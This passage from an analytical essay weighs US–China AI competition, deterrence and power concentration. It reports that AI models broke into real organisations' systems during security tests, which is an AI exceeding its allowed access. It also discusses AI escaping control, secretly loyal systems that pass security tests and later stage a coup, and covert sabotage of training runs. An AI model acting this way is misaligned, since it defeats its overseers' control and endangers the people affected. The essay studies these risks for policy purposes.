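| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls look better in both columns. But if Huang is right that China's production grows quickly only in response to strict controls, the choice is between the 5 at the top left and the 5 at the bottom right, and strict controls give America no larger lead by 2030. They would still raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. Whether that is worth the loss of sales and influence depends on how much America could achieve with a large lead in the next two years.

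### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Some people expect a short lead to become overwhelming in an intelligence explosion, when AI does most AI research and may also design better chips and the factories to make them. Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every year and one country is six months ahead. Its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the other's. If both countries speed up until capability doubles every month, and the lead is still six months, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable.

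Rhodium Group treats whether self-improving AI gives the leading country a decisive advantage or changes things gradually as the central dispute in chip policy. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if countries do not agree to slow down. At that rate, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. To match the 20-to-30-year gap between the armies in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, a country would need to be two to three years ahead, a much larger lead than America has now. If progress were even faster, a shorter lead would be enough.

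A country with superior technology would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, superintelligence could supply a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems and overwhelms its defences. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that such a weapon is very unlikely to succeed against a nuclear power.

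Fearon argues that a country once needed an army strong enough to keep invaders out, but with nuclear weapons it needs only the ability to destroy some of the invader's cities, even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this deterrent, a country with superior AI would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

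A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation in real conditions. If the defender had 100 weapons and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one survived. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys or by moving its submarines into a large lake where the attacker's ships cannot follow. It can protect its command systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks and using secret codes on paper.

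Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random in flight, and a country that expected its missiles to fail could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or hide them near enemy ports. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

Fearon argues convincingly that conquest would be difficult, but his argument has gaps. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers control of minds on that scale fanciful. His countermeasures also take time, and a defender that noticed the danger late might not finish them. Finally, his argument is about countries with well-protected nuclear forces. He accepts that better targeting and cyberattacks could help a country seize territory from a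 non-nuclear opponent, or land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. A lead in AI might therefore decide a war over Taiwan without enabling the winner to impose its will on the loser's homeland.

A country can also lose its lead while putting an invention to use. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. If both countries need the same time for this, the leader still gets its weapons first, but the delay gives its rival more warning. If the leader is slower, its rival can overtake it. A country that has a design eight months early but needs 36 months to deploy it will finish four months after a rival that needs only 24. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans build AGI first,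 stealing what it could, and counting on putting the technology to better use.

Superintelligence might shorten these delays by designing robots that build factories, but existing factories would have to make the first robots. A lead of six to nine months in models therefore looks too short to give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, unless software alone can provide one. A lead of several years could more plausibly be enough if the country also had the chips and industry to use it.

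### What easy alignment does to the lead

Alignment work slows both countries down, so making it easier saves both of them time. The table assumes America is eight months ahead and uses invented delays to show how much of that lead remains after each country has aligned its AI or decided not to.

| Situation | American delay | Chinese delay | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, equal care | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
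| Alignment hard, China skips it | 6 months | 0 | 2 months |
| Alignment hard, China takes longer | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Alignment easy | 0 | 0 | 8 months |

Easy alignment lengthens America's lead if China would otherwise have skipped alignment work, and shortens it if China would have needed more time for that work than America. China might well need more time because it has fewer chips for alignment research, though it would need less if American labs published their methods.

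Skipping alignment work may save less time than the second row suggests. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months, and that working more steadily might have been just as fast overall. A follower that ignored alignment could suffer the same setbacks or lose control of its AI. If alignment is easy, the follower avoids these problems even if it is careless, so America can no longer count on recklessness to set a rival back.

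Easy alignment also makes chips more valuable. When developers cannot trust their AI researchers, people have to check the work, which limits how much extra chips can speed up research. With trustworthy AI, a lab can turn more of its computing power directly into research. If America's 3.5-fold advantage in chips then made its research 2.5 times as fast as China's instead of 1.9 times, its lead would grow each year by 18 months of research at China's pace instead of 11. An American government confident about alignment would therefore have a stronger reason to keep its advantage in chips, even if it had less use for a head start.

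## Why a race between obedient AI systems can still lead to war

A country that is falling behind may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Its stronger rival can offer generous terms to keep the peace, but cannot guarantee that it will honour them once its lead has grown. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which James Fearon described in 1995 and Robert Powell developed further in 2006. It can cause a war even when both governments are rational and neither has misjudged the other.

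### A worked example

Suppose two countries are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If they go to war, the winner gets the whole prize every year from then on, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

The weakening country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Suppose its rival's AI will cut that chance to 10 percent by next year. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the rival could take everything without provoking a war. The most the rival can offer now is all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. The weakening country attacks because peace guarantees it only 1, while fighting now is worth 4.

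Both sides could do better than war. If the rival gave up this year's prize and promised a share worth 4 from next year on, the weakening country would get 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The rival would keep the other 5.4, which is more than the 4 it would get from a war today. But next year the rival could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it with 6. The most generous promise it would have reason to keep gives the weakening country 2 from next year on. That makes peace worth 2.8 to the weakening country, less than the 4 it would get from a war today.

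A smaller shift does not cause a war. If waiting cuts the weakening country's chance of winning only to 45 percent, fighting next year is worth 3.5, and the rival has to offer at least that much. Peace is then worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than fighting now is worth, so the country does not attack. Attacking now becomes the better choice only if waiting would cut its chance below about 43 percent.

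The speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size. A fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year leads to war, but the same fall spread evenly over ten years need not, provided the rival makes large concessions early. This is a reason to pace AI development even if alignment is easy.

Nuclear weapons make war less attractive by making it more destructive. If war did damage worth 4 to each side instead of 1, fighting today would be worth only 1, and peace would hold however far the weakening country's chances fell. But a government may fear losing more than the prize. Suppose that a country that loses a war, or becomes too weak to fight one, also loses its independence, which it values at 10. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. A war that did damage worth 7 would be worth 5 − 5 − 7 = −7, so the country would still choose to fight. It is doubtful that AI could threaten a nuclear power's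 independence, as Fearon has argued, but a frightened government might attack before finding out whether it could.

### What obedience changes

A weakening country also has to judge whether its rival's AI will work. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The AI could obey its owner, which would leave the weakening country with a guarantee of 0 from next year. It could prove useless, leaving the balance of power unchanged and the guarantee at 4. Or it could escape control and cause a disaster worth −20 to the weakening country. An attack today would stop the project and would still be worth 4.

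| The rival's AI | Obeys | Proves useless | Escapes control | What peace guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to align, failures harmless | 10% | 90% | 0% | 4.24 |
| Hard to align, failures dangerous | 10% | 60% | 30% | −2.24 |
| Easy to align | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Peace holds only in the top row. A country that expected its rival's AI to fail harmlessly has no reason to attack until it learns that alignment is easy. Under the top row's assumptions, it attacks once it thinks the chance that the AI will obey is above about one in six. A country that feared a disaster already had a reason to attack, and easy alignment weakens that reason without removing it. So easy alignment could make war more or less likely, depending on whether the other side had expected failure to be harmless or disastrous.

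It might also help solve the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could let countries make binding commitments. For instance, a country might train the AI systems that run its army to refuse orders to attack, and let its rival check that the training had worked. If the rival believed the result, a promise like the one worth 4.6 in the example would become credible.

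However, the owner could retrain the systems later or keep different ones in a hidden data centre. It might also refuse to let a rival inspect its military AI at all, because the inspector might learn how to defeat it. A binding promise would therefore require monitoring the chips as well as the models. Even so, the possibility of such promises is probably the best reason to hope that easy alignment would make war less likely.

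### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears its rival's AI project could attack the project instead of starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat could keep the peace. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, so no state gains by trying.

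The argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project already covers the case where alignment succeeds. A rival with a powerful AI endangers everyone if it loses control, and can threaten everyone else if it keeps control. Easy alignment removes only the first danger. Easy alignment may also make sabotage harder to defend in public, since other countries have more sympathy for stopping a project that could kill everyone than for preserving the saboteur's position.

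Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's power plant |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre |
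| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks and insiders can do enough damage. They also think defence is impractical. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

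The strategy asks governments to preserve this vulnerability. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centres. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance how they would escalate, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. An AI inspector could protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was breaking the rules. Easy alignment would help, since both countries would have to trust the inspector.

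In the worked example, sabotage can be better than war. If the balance of power stays even, the two countries can share the 2 that a war would waste, which makes peace worth about 5 to each. Suppose sabotage reduces the weakening country's payoff by 0.5. That country ends up with 4.5 if the sabotage stops the rival's project, and 3.5 if the sabotage fails and it goes to war anyway. An immediate attack would give it 4, so sabotage is better if it works more than half the time. Its chance of working depends on whether the saboteur can find the project, knows when to act and can avoid retaliation.

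#### Seeing the project

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that such a standoff is stable only if countries can see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while the strongest models need many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security also has to fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for a foreign government to watch the project and interfere with it.

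Aschenbrenner and others who want a national lead call for better security, which would make covert sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage became infeasible, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile attacks and would be dangerously unstable. Better security could therefore leave a rival with only the most violent ways to respond.

Secrecy also causes problems for the saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so engineers may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. This confusion helps the saboteur slow a project, but a country that doesn't know it was attacked won't learn to fear the next attack. A government that expects sabotage may also mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate.

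#### Drawing the line

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these thresholds among the "wicked problems", open-ended problems with no purely technical fix. Their clearest warning sign is AI research that runs without any people. But companies are approaching that point gradually, and a rival would struggle to say whether a lab where AI did 95 percent of the work had crossed the threshold.

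Gradual progress also makes threats less believable. In the ten-year version of the worked example, the weakening country's chance of winning falls by four percentage points each year. No single year's loss is worth a war, yet by the end the country is nearly helpless. A leading country could therefore advance in steps small enough to avoid a response. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections, which would make a line easier to enforce. But a country that benefits from an unclear line has little reason to agree to inspections.

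#### Keeping the conflict small

Governments might escalate by accident or because milder measures had stopped working. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and with an American government project that races for dominance. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of permanent authoritarian rule as medium with sabotage and high with the government project. If alignment is easy, the only remaining advantage of sabotage in these ratings is the lower risk of authoritarian rule. The ratings are judgments, and people with other expectations about either world could reasonably give different ones.

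Sabotage could still slow both sides, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count that in its favour. Slower change makes a commitment problem easier to manage. But an agreement between the two countries could slow them both without the attacks, if they could enforce it.

### Would a government really attack?

Advocates of racing rarely explain why the losing country wouldn't attack before it is beaten. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and states put their own survival first, a country has a strong reason to race, but the country that is losing also has a strong reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman name two further dangers, the loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. Of the three dangers, easy alignment removes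 only the loss of control.

An advocate of racing could avoid the trap by arguing that superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive advantage. A rival would then have less reason to start a war, though the race would also be less urgent. Aschenbrenner cannot easily argue this because his case depends on a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume America could build superintelligence without China launching a preventive war to stop its rival from becoming too strong.

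The historical evidence for either side is modest. In the early nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both cases to show that fear of a rival's new weapon can make an attack seem reasonable. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals. Rendall and colleagues point to other cases in which states that feared a rival's rise did go to war.

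Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a government might hold back. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power, and it is hard to imagine a government taking that risk over activity that looks harmless.

These reasons would weaken as the technology improved. Leaders would be less likely to dismiss superintelligence if they could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war because it would not accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. The most dangerous period may therefore come late in a race, when the threat is obvious and the weaker country thinks it still has time to stop its rival.

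Taiwan makes the problem worse because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. In the worked example, the two countries could trade shares of the prize without changing who would win a war. But a country that gained control of Taiwan's factories would have more computing power and might win the next dispute more easily, so neither side can safely make concessions over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war.

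### War through misjudgment

A race can also cause a war by making it hard to tell who is stronger. Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 10, each would lose 1 by fighting, and each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from a war, and no division of the prize can give both of them 6. They may fight even though neither country's power is changing. In this example, no peaceful division can satisfy both countries once their estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

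Rendall and colleagues think AI will encourage this kind of mistake. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. A country may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have disabled some of its weapons. During a crisis, leaders would have to interpret large amounts of AI-generated information while automated forces left them less time to think. In the extreme case, a government might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and the idea might appeal to a weaker state that feared losing its ability to retaliate.

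Easy alignment does little to prevent these mistakes. The owner of an aligned system may still be wrong about the enemy, and reliable automation makes it easier to act quickly on that error. Alignment would help more if systems honestly told leaders when their chances were poor. That depends on whether leaders want honest advice, since easy alignment would also let them build an adviser that agreed with them.

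The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. She argues, in the same RAND collection as Fearon's chapter on nuclear deterrence, that faster AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among the people who think advanced AI could reduce the misperception and miscalculation that lead to war. It might be less prone than human decision-makers to emotion and errors of reasoning. It could also help monitor arms control agreements, and rapid economic growth might leave countries with less to fight over.

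If misjudgment is the main danger, this is a good argument for getting through the uncertain period quickly. In the example above, if the two countries learned that each had a 50 percent chance of winning, both would expect 4 from a war and could easily agree to divide the prize. But better information does not solve a commitment problem. In the original worked example, both governments know every number, and the weakening country attacks because it knows how weak it will soon be. More accurate AI could even cause that war by convincing a complacent government that it was about to fall behind.

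Faster development could still help if it brought both countries to the same level at about the same time, because neither would then have to fear that the balance of power would soon shift against it. It could also leave a rival too little time to organise an attack. But when one country is ahead in chips and improving faster, faster development is more likely to widen the gap. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when the two sides are close and can see that they are, whereas advocates of a national lead want their own country to be clearly ahead.

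### The hotline

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, begin talks on the technology's risks and benefits, and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American statement refers to "super intelligence" because that is Trump's preferred name for all AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, so the agreement does not mean that either government thinks superintelligence has arrived.

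Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

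A hotline could be most useful after an accident. In July, American models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, an American official could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack and help to stop it. Easy alignment would make such accidents rarer, but it would also make the explanation harder to believe, because a break-in looks deliberate if everyone knows that AI systems do what their owners intend.

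After the leaders met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he did not expect competition between the two countries to affect the agreement. If both armies follow it, leaders will have more time to notice a false alarm. But outsiders would find it difficult to check whether a person had made a decision or had only approved a machine's recommendation.

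Neither agreement stops a leader from choosing to attack a rival before it becomes too strong. To reduce that danger, the two countries would have to limit how quickly the balance of power changes, for example by coordinating the pace of AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent again said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

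## What dominance does to power inside the winning country

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that the winner will still be a democracy after it wins. Elections and courts help keep it one, and so does a leader's need for soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to help overturn an election. Obedient AI could remove that check in a democracy as well as in the dictatorships that worry Aschenbrenner.

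Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is only 12 percent. If AI runs most of the forces and the plotter needs just two people, the chance is 81 percent. The true odds would differ because real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems likely to win. But each person a plotter has to ask could expose the plot.

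### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors that could let a few people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

One route is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state or a general could replace staff with systems that obey only that person, and would then not need human supporters for a coup. Because the leader already holds office, this can look like ordinary modernisation until late in the process. A president might automate the work of tax inspectors and prosecutors to save money, use the new systems against opponents, and automate the army last.

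Another route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could train systems that seem to serve the customer but really serve the company's head. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. The plotter would need control over how the systems are trained, but wouldn't need public office.

The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could build up power until they could stage a coup, perhaps with weapons nobody else knew existed.

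All of these routes depend on the AI obeying the plotter. A commenter on a post about *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could keep the power. Suppose a president values staying within the law at 60, ruling as a dictator at 100 and losing control of the AI at 0. If nothing else could go wrong, a coup is worth attempting only when the AI is more than 60 percent likely to obey. Easy alignment makes obedience nearly certain, so it removes a selfish reason for restraint at home, much as it does between rival countries.

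Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Easy alignment would help with the rules and the audits. A developer could train a military system to refuse an order to arrest the legislature, and it might refuse more dependably than a frightened soldier. But whoever controls the training can retrain the system to obey such an order.

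Buying from several suppliers helps only if no single supplier's systems are enough for a coup. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of selling systems that have a secret loyalty. If a coup would need all three sets of systems, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1 percent. If any one set would be enough, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent, and the government would be safer with one supplier.

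### Why obedient AI favours large organisations

An employer has to persuade and pay its staff, who can quit, sue or talk to a journalist. Developers have far more control over AI than employers have over staff, as Belrose and Pope argued. A government that spends more on staff adds people who may disagree with it, which it can avoid by spending the money on obedient AI instead. The richest organisations can buy the most AI, and only a few can afford to train a frontier model.

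AI could also spread power, because running a model costs far less than training it. Once a model can do a lawyer's work, millions of people can use it as their lawyer. But this spreads power only if the developer sells its best models widely, and a developer under government control may not.

The choice of strategy affects how concentrated AI development becomes. A pause that binds every leading developer gives smaller ones time to catch up, but if it binds only half of the leaders, the other half get further ahead. A race for national dominance gives a government a reason to gather chips and researchers in one place.

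### One national project or several developers

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to end up running the effort to build superintelligence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if it did. The table summarises the main effects.

| | One national project | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | Fewer systems to protect and more government help, but a more tempting target | More systems to attack, though the government can demand strong security |
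| Racing at home | Little, apart from rivalry between teams | Pressure to cut corners, but also a reason to expose competitors' faults |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips may lengthen the lead, or lead China to pool its own | Less provocation, but possibly a shorter lead |
| Power | Close ties to the government and no equal able to expose misconduct | More independent centres of power and better access for customers |

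Centralising development in a single project could greatly improve security. If four developers each face a 20 percent chance of losing their best model to spies, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent. A single project is safer as long as its own risk stays below that figure. But spies would try harder to steal from it and start earlier, and China is better able than anyone else to do both. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

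A single project could have built-in checks, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or a law barring it from lobbying or investing in the media. But the project would share access only because of a policy the government could reverse, whereas competing developers sell access because they would otherwise lose customers. Slowing down at the crucial moment might also be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a longer lead.

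Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Easy alignment strengthens that conclusion by weakening one argument for centralising. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that also raises concerns about a single project, acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards, but this matters less if safety is easy to achieve. A single project would still have the benefit of better security against theft, since a stolen model that is easy to align will obey the thief, but it would also still carry the danger of one group controlling everything.

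### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A recent dispute tested whether a company could refuse its government certain uses of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

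The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

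Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two different laws. On 27 August, the court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. By then, the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

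On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

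The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the armed forces can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Unlike the president, the head of an AI company is not elected. The danger of secret loyalties also gives governments a good general reason to distrust their suppliers, although the California court found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it had delivered.

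Anthropic's refusal was a weak check in any case. Its restrictions were contract terms that it could not enforce technically, and it could not see what the department did with Claude. Hegseth could also turn to other companies. Having several developers therefore restrains a government only if enough of them refuse, or if the law forbids the use regardless of who supplies the AI. A single national project would have no outside supplier that could refuse.

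Easy alignment would undercut some of Anthropic's reasons too. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that, when used for surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Neither objection would apply to a dependable model. His other point, that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, would become more urgent.

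### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names four tools that an autocrat could use for repression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists them as swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda sustained over years, and an AI strategist, or "virtual Bismarck". Amodei rejects any democracy's use of mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. He finds the weapons and the strategist harder to judge because a democracy may need them for defence. He worries that autonomous weapons may leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

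He would let democracies use all four tools against autocracies abroad. This makes the limits at home harder to keep, since a government that has built the tools for foreign use can easily use them on its own citizens.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes four legal safeguards:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority.
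- The law should ban fully autonomous weapons at home, ideally for police as well as soldiers.
- Agencies should no longer be able to get around privacy protections by buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies.
- Anyone facing action by the government, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The off switch comes closest to replacing the officer who refuses an order. It also depends on alignment, because the weapons must stop when a judge tells them to. None of the four proposals deals directly with propaganda. Amodei also wants checks on companies, since he doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control of AI. His own company, Anthropic, has a stake in where those limits are set. The Decoder adds that Anthropic has supplied Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track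 down migrants.

### Whether a constrained democracy is still safer

Supporters of a national lead can accept these dangers and still argue that a democracy with checks on its leaders is safer than an autocracy with the same power. A democratic leader would first have to overcome independent courts and real elections, which an autocrat does not face. This argument is hard to dispute if the only question is which country should win.

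But the way a country tries to win can affect whether it remains a democracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country with several developers has a 60 percent chance of beating an autocratic rival and, if it wins, a 95 percent chance of remaining a democracy. The chance that a democracy ends up in control is 57 percent. If a rushed national project raises the chance of winning to 80 percent but lowers the chance of remaining a democracy to 70 percent, the overall chance falls slightly, to 56 percent. The rush is worthwhile only if the chance of remaining a democracy stays above about 71 percent.

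The reply supports a race only if the checks are also in place before AI can replace the people who now provide them. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. Courts and legislators would need their own experts and their own access to AI as strong as the president's to tell whether the government was obeying them.

People in other countries also need protection, because they have no vote in the winning one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. It favours a project led by a coalition of democracies under an arrangement with a fixed end. The project would share major benefits with outsiders and credibly assure them that it would respect their sovereignty. A project built for one country's dominance could not easily give such assurances.

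Finally, an autocratic victory has to be the real alternative to dominance. If the rival would accept a mutual pause, dominance should instead be compared with a world in which nobody has that power yet.

A pause would give legislators time to create legal checks while governments still depended on human soldiers and officials. It would not stop a government from using existing models for surveillance, and Barnett warns that a very long pause might require a police state. A country with a lead could gain some of the same time by slowing down alone, and easy alignment would leave more of that time for legal checks.

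Some of the most useful delays don't have to slow AI research. A government under foreign threat may feel forced to automate its army, but it faces much less pressure to automate its police. It could keep human police officers, with the right to refuse unlawful orders, and lose little or none of its lead.

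## Whether misuse alone can justify a pause

Like governments, a terrorist group, a criminal gang or one determined person could misuse obedient AI. Some people would want a pause for that reason even if alignment were solved. If alignment is easy, a developer can train a model to refuse such people and expect the refusals to hold, but anyone with their own copy of a model can just as easily train it to help. Whether the remaining danger justifies pausing frontier development depends on how often people try to cause a catastrophe, how much AI helps them and what other obstacles they face.

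### From intent to catastrophe

Misuse leads to catastrophe only through a chain of events. Someone has to want to cause mass harm and has to get access to a model that can help them. They have to make a serious attempt, which may take months of work and a lot of money. The attempt has to succeed despite technical difficulties and the police. How much damage it does then depends on defences such as vaccines or backup systems.

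Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one serious attempt a year to cause a catastrophe, and that without AI it has a 1 percent chance of success. That would lead to one catastrophe a century on average. If help from AI raises the chance to 10 percent, the average rises to one a decade.

Now suppose that safeguards deny help in 90 percent of attempts. Those attempts go ahead with their original 1 percent chance, so the average chance of success is

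(0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 1.9%.

That is 0.019 catastrophes a year, or about one every 53 years. The safeguards remove nine-tenths of the danger that AI added but don't reduce the danger that existed before it.

Changes elsewhere in the chain can matter as much. If more people attempt attacks because they have become easier, and serious attempts rise from one a year to five, the figure rises from 0.019 to 0.095 even with the safeguards. If better defences stop half the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the figure falls from 0.019 to 0.0095, slightly below the level before AI. Defences also work against attackers who use an old model or none.

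### What a pause would have to prevent

A pause keeps new models from adding to the danger. By the rule for delay used earlier, misuse alone justifies a one-year pause if

serious attempts a year × rise in success from new models × share of attempts that get past safeguards × deaths per catastrophe > lives lost by waiting.

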